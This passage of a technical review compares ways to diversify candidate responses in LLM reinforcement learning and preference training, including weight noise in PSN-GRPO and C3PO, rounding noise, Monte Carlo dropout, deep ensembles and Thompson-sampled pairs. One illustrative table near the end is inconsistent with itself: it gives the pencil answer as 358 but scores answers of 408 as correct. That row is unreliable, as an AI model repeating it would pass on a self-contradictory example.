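Bai and colleagues give an example of a newly discovered strategy in which the model reaches the right answer through wrong intermediate counts. The task is to count the red and blue colourings of an octagon's corners for which some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The baseline model repeatedly made the systematic error of assuming that the colouring itself had to be symmetric. The PSN-GRPO model reached the correct total of 115, but its count, as the paper sets it out, includes 20 colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The true numbers are 28, 56 and 22. For instance, the model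 wrongly rules out two adjacent blue corners, although a rotation by two positions works. The errors happen to cancel, so a checker that looks only at the final answer would reward the response in full.

Weight noise also tends to make single attempts less reliable. With Qwen3-4B-Base and a noise scale of 0.001, average pass@1 fell from 33.8% to 31.9%, while pass@256 rose only from 72.0% to 72.5%. Bai and colleagues report separate pass@256 scores for four of the five benchmarks, all of which rose, by up to 3.7 points. The average rose by only 0.5 points, so the score on the fifth, AMC 2023, must have fallen by about 5 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger noise scale of 0.006 gave the highest average pass@256 but a lower pass@1 than 0.004 or 0.005, and on the two AIME contests more noise generally made results worse.

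One of their experiments bears on whether the noise has to act deep inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with noise in all the layers, in the feed-forward layers only, or in the output matrix only, and compared the three at their best noise scales. Noise in the feed-forward layers gave the highest pass@128 and pass@256. Noise in the output matrix acts much like a random bias on the logits, so this is some evidence that such a bias would be a weaker source of training responses. In the voting experiments of Dufour and colleagues, however, a random bias did about as well as weight noise. The evidence here is also indirect, because the effect of noise in the output matrix still depends somewhat on the context.

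### Shared and separate draws of noise

The candidates in a group can share one draw of weight noise, as in PSN-GRPO, or each can have its own. Suppose that, on a certain prompt, 90% of draws leave the model always wrong and the other 10% lower its error rate to 50%. If eight candidates share a draw, the group can contain both right and wrong answers only when that draw lowers the error rate, so about 10% of groups are mixed. If each candidate has its own draw, each is wrong with probability 0.95, and 34% of groups are mixed.

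| Draws of noise per group | Candidates per draw | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 18% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 8 | 1 | 34% |

The average number of correct candidates is 0.4 per group in every row. With a shared draw, correct candidates come in clusters of about four, and most groups have none. An even split between right and wrong answers produces a larger update than a single correct answer, but not by enough to make up for the groups with none. The factor at the front of Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of GRPO's update averages 0.046 with one shared draw and 0.118 with eight separate ones.

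A group is at least as likely to contain both right and wrong candidates with separate draws as with a shared draw. With a shared draw, the chance that all $G$ candidates are wrong is the average of $p^G$ over the possible draws, where $p$ is the error rate under a draw. With separate draws, the chance is $\bar{p}^G$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average error rate, and this is never larger. The same holds for the chance that all are right. If every draw gives the same error rate, mixed groups are equally likely under both methods.

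Separate draws also change what the model can learn from a group. If one noisy copy subtracts the 50 pencils that the school gave away and three others add them, the update favours subtraction. A group sampled from a single copy contains that contrast only if the copy sometimes subtracts and sometimes adds.

### Several noisy copies in one group

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested both arrangements. Their three methods use the same total of 16 responses per prompt:

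| Method | Noisy copies | How the responses are compared |
|---|---|---|
| B3PO | 1 | One group of 16 |
| M3PO | 4 | Four groups of 4, one for each copy |
| C3PO | 4 | One group of 16, with 4 from each copy |

M3PO averages the updates from its four groups, which makes the update less dependent on a single draw, but it does not compare responses from different copies. Only C3PO includes differences between the copies in the contrast.

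The noise comes from IVON, an optimiser that learns a noise scale for each weight along with the weight itself. It sets the scale to

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}$$

where $h$ estimates how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes, and $\delta$ is a very small constant. Weights to which the loss is more sensitive therefore get less noise. The setting $\lambda$ controls the overall amount, with larger values giving less noise.

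B3PO and M3PO compute each update at the same noisy weights that generated the responses, so they have no mismatch to correct. C3PO computes the update on a freshly drawn noisy copy. It drops any response whose total probability under this copy is less than half or more than twice its probability under the copy that generated it. Without this filter, the training reward hardly rose.

The filter may also discard some of the most useful responses. In the example with ten British spellings, suppose a noisy copy produces "our" half the time, while the copy used for the update produces it 12% of the time. A response with all ten spellings right then has a ratio below one millionth, so C3PO drops it, although it still affects the other responses' advantages because C3PO computes those before filtering. Truncated importance sampling would keep the response and give each of the ten tokens a weight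 of about 0.24.

The table shows average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks after training, with standard errors. Polaris, one of three baselines that explore through token choice, raises the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 when the policy's token distribution becomes too concentrated.

| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.99 ± 0.51 | 45.37 ± 0.35 |
| GRPO with Polaris | 41.47 ± 0.54 | 45.78 ± 0.32 |
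| B3PO | 42.73 ± 0.48 | 46.19 ± 0.37 |
| M3PO | 43.22 ± 0.49 | 46.39 ± 0.36 |
| C3PO | 44.04 ± 0.46 | 46.88 ± 0.38 |

C3PO's lead over GRPO is about 1.5 times the combined standard error on Olmo-3 and 2.9 times on Qwen2.5-Math. These standard errors account for the random choice of test responses but not for differences between training runs, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the Olmo-3 comparison with three random seeds. C3PO scored higher each time, by 0.89 points on average (p = 0.027). I am confident that the effect is real but small.

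The gains were largest on the hardest benchmarks. The same pattern appeared in programming, where C3PO scored 15.17 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 13.77 for GRPO.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested whether weight noise produced more useful groups by comparing each method with GRPO prompt by prompt during training. They call a prompt "rescued" if the method produced at least one correct response where GRPO produced none, and "lost" in the opposite case. M3PO and C3PO rescued more prompts than they lost throughout training, and B3PO did so mainly at the start. The three token-based baselines did not rescue more prompts than they lost. The early results are better evidence about exploration because, late in training, a policy that has already improved will solve more prompts whether or not its current noise helps.

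M3PO and C3PO were also the only methods that consistently produced fewer incorrect responses and fewer malformed ones (those from which the checker could not extract an answer) than GRPO. Polaris produced more malformed responses, as expected from a higher temperature. But it makes only one fixed change of temperature, so it is a weaker test of temperature than the range Bai and colleagues tried.

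C3PO is sensitive to the amount of noise. The table gives the Olmo-3 averages for three settings of $\lambda$ and the noise scale each implies at the start of training.

| Initial noise scale | B3PO | M3PO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 41.90 | 42.93 | 0 (collapsed) |
| 0.001 | 42.73 | 43.22 | 44.04 |
| 0.0003 | 42.19 | 43.59 | 41.42 |

GRPO scored 42.99, so C3PO beat it at only one of the three settings. Qwen2.5-Math needed the smallest scale, because C3PO's training became erratic at 0.001.

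Weight noise also didn't work as a replacement for token sampling. When each of the 16 responses came from its own noisy copy of the model with greedy decoding, the reward fluctuated widely, and even the most stable run did markedly worse than ordinary C3PO. Two noisy copies per group, with token sampling providing the remaining variety, were enough to get most of the gain.

C3PO needs almost the same number of arithmetic operations as GRPO, but a training step took 4.18 minutes, compared with 2.72 for GRPO. Current software generates text most efficiently in large batches from one model, and C3PO has to load four models in turn. Venkatkrishna and colleagues expect better software to remove most of the extra time. Until then, GRPO could run about 50% more steps in the same time.

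### Why plain noise helped in one study and not the other

Bai and colleagues report gains from *isotropic* noise, which has the same scale for every weight it affects. But in Venkatkrishna and colleagues' experiments, C3PO with isotropic noise averaged 42.12 on Olmo-3, below GRPO's 42.99.

The choice of measure may explain much of this conflict. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured pass@1, which isotropic noise also lowered on Qwen3-4B in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The clearest gains from PSN-GRPO were in pass@256, which Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not use to judge their methods. Isotropic noise could well produce a model that is right less often on a single attempt but solves more problems in 256 attempts. The studies also differ in the models, the number of noisy copies, the layers given noise and the correction for mismatch. The 0.87-point deficit is small enough that evaluation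 error alone could produce it.

It is also unclear whether C3PO did better because it learned the noise scales. IVON's curvature estimate is a running average that keeps 99.99% of its old value at each step, so after the 559 training steps the starting value still has about 95% of the weight in the average. That starting value was the same for every model weight, so the noise could have become far from isotropic only where the new curvature estimates were very large. Even after a longer phase of supervised training, fewer than 8% of the estimates had moved more than 10% from their starting value, and starting C3PO with those estimates made no clear difference.

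The change of optimiser also complicates the comparison with GRPO. GRPO and the token-based baselines used AdamW, a standard optimiser, while all three noisy methods used IVON. Because IVON computes updates at perturbed weights, it favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. This could improve a model even if its candidate responses were no more useful. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) adds noise inside the feed-forward layers to gain this kind of robustness, not to vary the candidates.

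B3PO gives a rough idea of how much this matters, since it uses IVON but puts only one noisy copy in each group. It accounts for 0.82 points of C3PO's 1.51-point lead over GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math, and none of the lead on Olmo-3. C3PO beats B3PO by 0.69 points on Qwen2.5-Math and 1.31 on Olmo-3. These differences are the best available estimates of what separate draws add, although the two methods also compute the update differently. A cleaner test would run AdamW with C3PO's noise, or IVON with responses from the clean policy.

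### Rounding error as weight noise

*QeRL* uses rounding error as weight noise. It rounds the model's weights to four bits, freezes them, and trains a small set of additional weights called a LoRA adapter. The same rounded model writes the responses and receives the update through the adapter.

Since every candidate has the same rounding error, *QeRL* also adds random noise. It places this noise in the normalisation layers, where one random number rescales a whole channel of the network, and reduces the noise scale exponentially over ten stages. The paper describes the noise as redrawn for each forward pass. If this is literally true, the noise changes at every token, so the method may not test noise that is held fixed across tokens.

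The results on GSM8K don't support a general benefit from rounding. The table shows accuracy after training with GRPO.

| Weights during training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, with adapter | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| 4-bit NF4, with adapter | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| 4-bit MXFP4, with adapter | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| 4-bit NVFP4, with adapter | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| 4-bit NVFP4, with adapter and added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
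| 16-bit, all weights trained | 84.4% | 91.2% |

All three four-bit formats perturb the weights, but only NVFP4 beat the 16-bit adapter. If noise were the cause of the improvement, the other two formats should probably have helped too. On harder problems, rounding to NVFP4 changed the average score by +1.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, +0.3 for 14 billion and −0.8 for 32 billion. Adding random noise then changed the scores by −0.6, +1.5 and +4.2 points, respectively. The gain on the largest model is substantial, but much of it comes from AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, which have few problems.

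In *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from rounding. With Qwen3-8B, training an adapter on NF4 weights gave an average reward of 0.556, compared with 0.594 for ordinary GRPO. The two runs also differed in how many weights were trained, so rounding may not explain the whole difference. When they trained all the weights but rounded them to eight bits in every calculation, the reward was 0.496, barely above the untrained model's 0.473.

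Other developers round the weights only when generating responses, to save time, and then update the full-precision model. This is closer to PSN-GRPO with a single fixed perturbation. Zhou and colleagues report that the mismatch seems to help exploration at first but destabilises training later, as the policy becomes more confident. Rewards under C3PO with isotropic noise similarly rose faster than GRPO's at first, then levelled off at about the same height. Both results favour reducing the noise over time, as *QeRL* does. The better of Bai and colleagues' two rules may do the opposite, since it raises the noise when the policy becomes confident and repetitive.

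Long responses can also lose coherence when the perturbation is fixed. *QaRL* (2026) found that long responses from models with rounded weights tend to become repetitive and garbled, even though the rounding error is the same at every token. A 30-billion-parameter model's results improved by 5.5 points when the training calculation also used the rounded weights and the objective limited the effect of bad responses.

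### Noise in preference training

The closest experiment with preference labels is Yang, Le and colleagues' *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (2025), or DNPO. It builds on SPIN, which pairs a response from a dataset with one from the current model and always treats the model's response as rejected. In DNPO, GPT-4o-mini scores both responses, and the one with the higher score is treated as chosen.

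DNPO adds its noise after both responses have been generated. During the loss calculation, it perturbs the logits that the reference model gives to the tokens of the rejected response. A small trainable layer sets the size of the noise to narrow the gap between the two responses, which keeps the loss from becoming too small to drive further learning. Because the responses are already fixed, the noise can't add new content to them or expose an error they share.

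It doesn't change the direction of a pair's update to the policy either. The DPO gradient for one pair is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]$$

The reference model appears only in $m$, so adding noise to it changes only how much each pair counts. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy still equals the reference model, so $m = 0$ and the factor in front is 0.5. If noise lowers the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model by 10, $m$ becomes −1 and the factor rises to 0.73. The update is then 46% larger but otherwise the same.

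Over three rounds of training with Zephyr-7B, adding trainable noise to SPIN raised the average benchmark score by 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Fixed-size noise raised it by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 points. These gains are evidence about the weighting of pairs, not about weight noise as a source of candidates.

No published study seems to compare weight noise directly with temperature sampling as the source of pairs for DPO. The results from training with correctness checks may not carry over, because much of C3PO's apparent advantage comes from turning groups of wrong answers into groups with both right and wrong answers, whereas a preference judge can rank two wrong answers. On the other hand, DPO can use a response however unlikely the policy was to write it, so it wouldn't need the filter that makes C3PO drop its most unusual candidates. An experiment would have to draw separate noise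 for each candidate, tune the baseline's temperature, and use the same judge and number of responses for both methods.

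## Dropout, ensembles and doubt about the model itself

Until someone runs that experiment, part of the case for weight noise rests on an older idea from statistics, that many different settings of a network's weights usually fit its training data about equally well but can disagree about a new prompt. Token sampling shows the range of answers from one setting, while changing the weights can show where the settings disagree. If they disagree mostly where the model is wrong, weight noise would produce contrasting responses where they are useful for training.

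### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* means that several answers are plausible given the model. *Epistemic uncertainty* means that the data do not settle which model is right. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) point out in *Concrete Dropout* that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty but can't remove random noise in what the model is trained to predict.

Both kinds enter the Bayesian formula for the probability of a response, which Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, apply to language models:

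$$p(y\mid x,D) = \int \Big[\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,\theta)\Big]\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The product in brackets is the probability that one setting of the weights, $\theta$, gives to the whole response, token by token. The *posterior* $p(\theta\mid D)$ measures how plausible that setting is given the training data $D$. Output-space sampling draws responses with this probability at a single $\theta$, while weight perturbation varies $\theta$ itself. Gaussian noise around the trained weights is only a crude approximation of the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large language model.

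The integral is outside the product, so each $\theta$ generates a complete response. Bayesian sampling therefore requires held noise, in the terms used earlier. Suppose two settings are equally plausible, and one always spells words like "colour" with "our" while the other always uses "or". In a response with ten such words, drawing a setting once per response makes all ten spellings British half the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time when a new setting is drawn before each word.

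One can measure the two parts with *entropy*, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two. Write $p_\theta$ for the answer distribution under one setting and $\bar p$ for the average over settings. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p)]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within a setting, and the second is the disagreement between settings. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use a split into aleatoric and epistemic parts to find the data points that would teach a model most.

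The table applies the formula to three invented prompts, with two equally plausible settings A and B.

| Prompt | Setting A | Setting B | Within settings | Between settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest one of two good names for a cat | 50% each | 50% each | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Add or subtract the pencils given away? | 99.9% add | 99.9% subtract | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| How many pencils are in a gross? | 99.9% "100" | 99.9% "100" | 0.01 | 0 |

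On the open-ended prompt, all the variety comes from token sampling, and changing the weights adds nothing. The second row is the favourable case for weight noise. Each setting of the weights looks certain on its own, so resampling from one would almost never produce a contrast, but taking one response from each would. In the third row, the model is certain and wrong, and so is every plausible alternative setting of the weights. Both measures are therefore close to zero, as they would be if the model knew the answer.

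The names of the two kinds can mislead, because a language model's token probabilities also reflect gaps in what it has learned. The pencil question has one right answer, so nothing about it is random, yet the model in the earlier example gave 398 a probability of 11%. Conversely, a network can give one answer a very high softmax probability on an input unlike anything in its training data, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The formula separates variation within a setting from variation between settings, but doesn't identify the cause of either.

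### Wrong answers that repeat

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives an idea of how often a model is certain but wrong. The paper uses *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, to detect *hallucinations*, meaning plausible but false answers. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a wrong answer to a question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, its ten sampled responses were identical about 12% of the time.

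The detector also made mistakes on open-ended questions. Some questions in NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, have several valid answers. A model that gives different correct answers to one of these questions has high entropy, so the detector wrongly flags it.

To make wrong answers vary more, Li and colleagues trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. With the detection threshold set so that 80% of correct answers passed, the share of wrong NQ-Open answers that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0%. For SQuAD, the share was 30.3% before and 22.4% after. So a modest amount of training can make models repeat many errors less consistently. But training on single answers sometimes helped detection too, and the varied answers did better in only seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The experiment also gives little evidence of whether the new variety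 included correct answers, which a training comparison needs.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. Programs normally use it only during training, with a new random selection of units for each example. Gal and Ghahramani left it on to estimate uncertainty:

1. Draw a random mask that keeps each unit with probability $p$ and sets the others to zero.
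2. Run the input through the masked network and record the output.
3. Repeat with $T$ different masks.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as the model's uncertainty.

The total variance of a numerical prediction is the variance of the noise in the data plus the variance across dropout masks. If four masks give 4, 6, 5 and 5, the prediction is their mean, 5, and the variance across masks is 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.25, the total is 0.75.

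Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing a column of the next weight matrix, so each dropout mask amounts to a different setting of the weights. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout approximately fits this collection of masked networks to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of unknown functions. In one test, they trained a network on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used it to predict a value far beyond the data. The ordinary network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. Leaving dropout on still gave an implausible prediction, but the large spread showed that it was uncertain.

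A written response would have to use the same dropout mask for every token, because a new mask at each token would redraw the noise.

### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of predictions under dropout doesn't behave like epistemic uncertainty, because it need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give the simplest version of the argument in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If you copy every example in a dataset a thousand times, the average training loss doesn't change, so with a fixed dropout rate and regularisation, the trained network and its spread don't change either.

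Repeated measurements of one quantity show the same problem. A network with $d$ units predicts the quantity by adding up the units that dropout keeps. After training, its predictions have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation

$$\sigma = \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}$$

With ten units and $p = 0.5$, a mean prediction of 10 has a spread of about 3.2, whether the network was trained on ten measurements or ten million. If the measurements average zero, the spread is zero, even with only two measurements. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the regularisation weakens as the dataset grows, so duplicating the data can change $\mu$ slightly, but the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\mu$ depends on neither the amount of data nor the regularisation.

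This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays slightly more often, and picks whichever looks better under a random dropout mask. Some masks switch off every unit that supports the better option, so the agent keeps choosing the worse option at a rate that does not fall to zero as it gathers more data.

The main reply is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. With a fixed dataset, a developer can try several rates and keep the one that gives the best predictions on held-out examples, but an agent that keeps collecting data would have to repeat this search as its dataset grows. Gal and colleagues instead learn the rate by gradient descent. Their loss contains a term that pushes the rate towards 50%, and they divide this term by the number of examples, so its influence fades as data accumulate.

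They tested the method on noisy points along a straight line. With 10 points, the network learned to drop nearly half of its units in every layer. With 10,000 points, it dropped between 20% and 40%, depending on the layer. The epistemic uncertainty fell as intended, and the estimated noise in the data approached the true value. The spread now responds to the amount of data, which answers the objection in its strict form. Osband and colleagues reply that the method doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference. A dropout rate of at least 20% after 10,000 points on a straight line looks high, though the network was far larger than the task required.

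Dropout can also greatly overestimate uncertainty at points the network was trained on. In a regression example in *NOMU* (2021), its spread at every training point was more than 100 times the standard deviation of the noise.

Generating candidate responses doesn't require accurate uncertainty estimates, so these criticisms matter less for training than for decisions that rely on those estimates. They do weaken the assumption that dropout changes a model's answers mainly where it lacks knowledge. If the dropout rate is fixed, it also changes answers that the data have settled.

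A more basic obstacle is that many language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers, so the theory behind Monte Carlo dropout doesn't apply to them. When Liu and colleagues switched off 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward layers anyway, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With small additive noise instead, accuracy was 70.8%. Jung's latent-reasoning method, described earlier, uses dropout to vary candidates, but training a model with dropout is different from adding it to a finished model.

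### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Averaging their predictions usually improves accuracy, and their disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says five is common and adding more brings diminishing returns.

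Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked whether adding noise to one trained network can replace training several separately. They compared the networks' predictions, because networks with very different weights can still behave alike. In one test, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. For each method, they computed the divergence between the predictions of five versions of the network. This divergence measures the same disagreement as the second term of the entropy formula.

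| Source of the five versions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Steps in random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Saved states from a single training run | 0.153 |
| Correlated Gaussian noise along five directions | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian noise on each weight | 0.034 |

Models from separate training runs disagreed more than twice as much as any models taken from near a single solution. Independent Gaussian noise, the type closest to what Bai and colleagues use, gave the least variety. But the noise was scaled to how much each weight fluctuated late in training, so the low variety partly reflects small noise.

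Fort and colleagues compared each altered network's accuracy with how often it disagreed with the original. Adding more noise to one trained network could increase disagreement, but it lost more accuracy than training separate networks did. The difference was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks. An ensemble of separately trained networks also improved further when each member contributed several noisy versions.

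In preference training, weight noise therefore probably exposes errors on which nearby models disagree but misses errors they all make. A larger noise scale may damage everything else before it exposes these shared errors. C3PO, for instance, collapsed at the largest noise scale that Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Fort and colleagues studied fairly small image classifiers, while Gan and Isola found that the neighbourhood of a pretrained language model becomes more varied as the model grows. No one has repeated the comparison with several large language models trained from scratch, which would be extremely expensive. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times is a weaker substitute, because all the copies start from the same weights. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, the random starting weights contributed more variety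 than the random order of the training data. A method that found several solutions from one starting point also gave less variety than separate starts.

Even separately trained networks can share errors that come from their data. If every training text gives a gross as 100 instead of 144, every network will learn the wrong number. Osband and colleagues describe a version of this problem in reinforcement learning. An ensemble trained only on rewards of zero may predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to try anything new. They therefore add a different fixed random network to each member of the ensemble. The trainable part learns to cancel the random part where there are data, but elsewhere the members' predictions still differ. This adds variety but no new facts, so in a language model it might replace a confident wrong answer with several arbitrary ones.

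### Noise in hidden activations

Liu and colleagues test whether a perturbed language model's answers vary more on questions it gets wrong. For each response, they draw one vector of random numbers between 0 and a small maximum and add it to the activations (the internal values) of the feed-forward layers in roughly the upper third of the network. They use the same vector at every token, which is nearly equivalent to changing the layers' bias weights for the whole response. The model then samples its tokens at temperature 0.5. They generate ten responses to each question, and high entropy among the final answers suggests that the most common one is wrong.

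AUROC measures how well entropy detects wrong answers. It is the chance, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong has higher entropy than one it gets right, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. With Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, adding noise raised AUROC from 71.56 to 76.14. Majority-vote accuracy barely changed, from 23.6% to 24.1%.

Raising the temperature didn't seem to give the same benefit as adding noise. Without noise, detection stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, while adding noise at 0.8 improved it further. Liu and colleagues also measured answer entropy from noise alone, with greedy decoding, and compared it with the entropy from token sampling alone. The correlation across questions was 0.58, which they take as evidence that the two capture complementary kinds of uncertainty. They may be right, but an entropy estimate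 from ten responses is quite imprecise, so two separate batches of ordinary samples would also correlate at less than 1. Without knowing that correlation, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall from 1 reflects a real difference between noise and token sampling.

Llama-2-7B-chat dates from 2023 and gets most GSM8K questions wrong, so it is a poor guide to current models. Five other models, all from 2023 or 2024, gave similar results. Across the six models, noise raised AUROC by 2.1 to 6.7 points on GSM8K, by 1.0 to 3.0 on CommonsenseQA and by 0.0 to 1.9 on TriviaQA. The gains may be larger on GSM8K because the models reason in several steps there, which gives the noise more chances to change the answer.

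The comparison somewhat favours the noise, because Liu and colleagues tuned its size on validation data for each combination of model and dataset but kept the temperature at 0.5. When they used one relative noise level for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all three datasets, the gain on GSM8K fell from 6.2 points to 3.4. They also compared the noise only with token sampling and prompt changes, not with a held logit bias, which might do as well, since it matched weight noise in most of Dufour and colleagues' voting tests.

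Greater variety on wrong answers is useful in a source of candidates because the responses then differ where the model needs correction. But variety that helps detection may not help training. If ten responses give ten different wrong answers, the detector works perfectly, while GRPO with a correctness check gives every response zero advantage. The nearly constant majority-vote accuracy doesn't show how often noise would help training, because a single correct response would lose the vote but still give the group a contrast.

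Activation noise has a practical advantage for training. Each response in a batch can have its own noise vector while sharing the same stored weights, and Liu and colleagues noticed no slowdown. C3PO loads several models, whereas activation noise could perturb a single model differently for each candidate. The update would still need to correct for the mismatch between the noisy model and the policy.

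### Distributions over adapters

Recent work on Bayesian language models mostly freezes the pretrained model and treats only a LoRA adapter as uncertain. In the predictive integral, $\theta$ then stands for the adapter alone. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw several adapters from an approximate posterior and average their predictions. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain that posterior. *BaRA* (2026) lists some that fit a Gaussian around an adapter after training and others that learn the mean and spread during training.

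One version is close to dropout. A LoRA adapter adds a sum of simple components to a weight matrix, and the number of components is its *rank*. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off components both during training and when the model answers. With eight components, there are 256 possible on/off patterns, or masks. They report much better *calibration*, meaning that the probabilities the model gives its answers match how often it is right, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. Because the adapter is trained with random masks from the start, it avoids the damage caused by adding dropout to a finished model.

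*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds noise to the adapter, with the amount depending on the input. On a materials-science task, the resulting uncertainty tracked the model's errors more closely than disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained adapters did. This doesn't contradict Fort and colleagues, because the adapters in an ensemble share one pretrained model and so lack most of the independence of fully separate models.

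Adapter methods measure the uncertainty that the fine-tuning data don't resolve. If an error comes from pretraining and the fine-tuning data don't address it, every draw shares the frozen weights behind the error, and the adapters aren't trained to correct it. Noise in the adapters could still change the error by chance. These methods aim to improve calibration and accuracy, so their results don't show whether sampling adapters would produce better candidate responses.

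### Uncertainty about which response is better

In preference training, there can be uncertainty in the generator about what to write and in the reward model about which of two finished responses a person would prefer. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to label, and left the generator unchanged.

For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model sampled 100 responses. Their reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that all read the same frozen internal representation from Gemini Nano. The training loss held each network near its own random starting weights, much as Osband and colleagues keep the members of an ensemble from agreeing where there are no data. The best method, *double Thompson sampling*, then chose a pair as follows:

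1. Pick one of the ten networks at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick a network at random again and take its favourite.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat the second step, up to 30 times.
4. If they are still the same, choose the second response at random.

Each response in the pair is therefore usually one that some plausible reward model scores highest. A simulated rater based on the larger Gemini Pro model labelled the pair, and the ten networks trained on that label.

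Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with labelling two random samples, with favouring responses that a single reward model scored highly, and with *infomax*, which selects the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ten networks. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it uses labels to rank responses that are clearly not the best.

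The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also matters for the labels, since two labels from the simulated rater for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average. If all ten networks predict an even split, the outcome is uncertain but the networks agree, so under infomax a label for that pair would add no information. A single reward model's prediction doesn't distinguish such a pair from one on which the model lacks data.

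The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the computation, since the generator writes 100 responses for every pair. The experiment trained only the reward model. At test time, the system sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano and returned the highest-scoring one, so the result doesn't show how much a policy would gain from training on the selected pairs. No human raters took part.

Choosing pairs well can't correct an error that all the responses share. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being right, a set of 100 contains a correct one only 9.5% of the time. When the set contains exactly one, a random pair includes it 2% of the time, and a good selection method could do much better. Weight noise would have to help before pairs are chosen, by making a correct response more likely to appear among the 100.

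## Temperature, number of samples and the usefulness of variety

Weight noise is one way to make rare responses appear. Developers can also get more varied candidates without changing the weights, by raising the temperature or drawing more samples for each prompt. Either method is much easier, but in several experiments the extra variety made the trained model worse.

### Wording, answers and quality

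Candidates can differ in wording, answer or quality, and more variety in one needn't mean more in the others. The table shows three invented sets of four candidates for the pencil question, whose answer is 358.

| Candidates | Wordings | Answers | Scores from a correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different explanations, all ending in 358 | 4 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Four different explanations, ending in 348, 366, 408 and 458 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
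| One short calculation, with 408 in two copies and 398 in two | 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Only the last set gives GRPO anything to learn from, even though its candidates are the most alike.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways, then asked each version sixteen times for five words that could appear in a story called "The Eyes of the World". One version used 31 different words and the other 58, but a reward model gave both the same average score, 0.1512.

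The usual measure of variety in quality for preference pairs is the *reward margin*, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

### Temperature when building pairs

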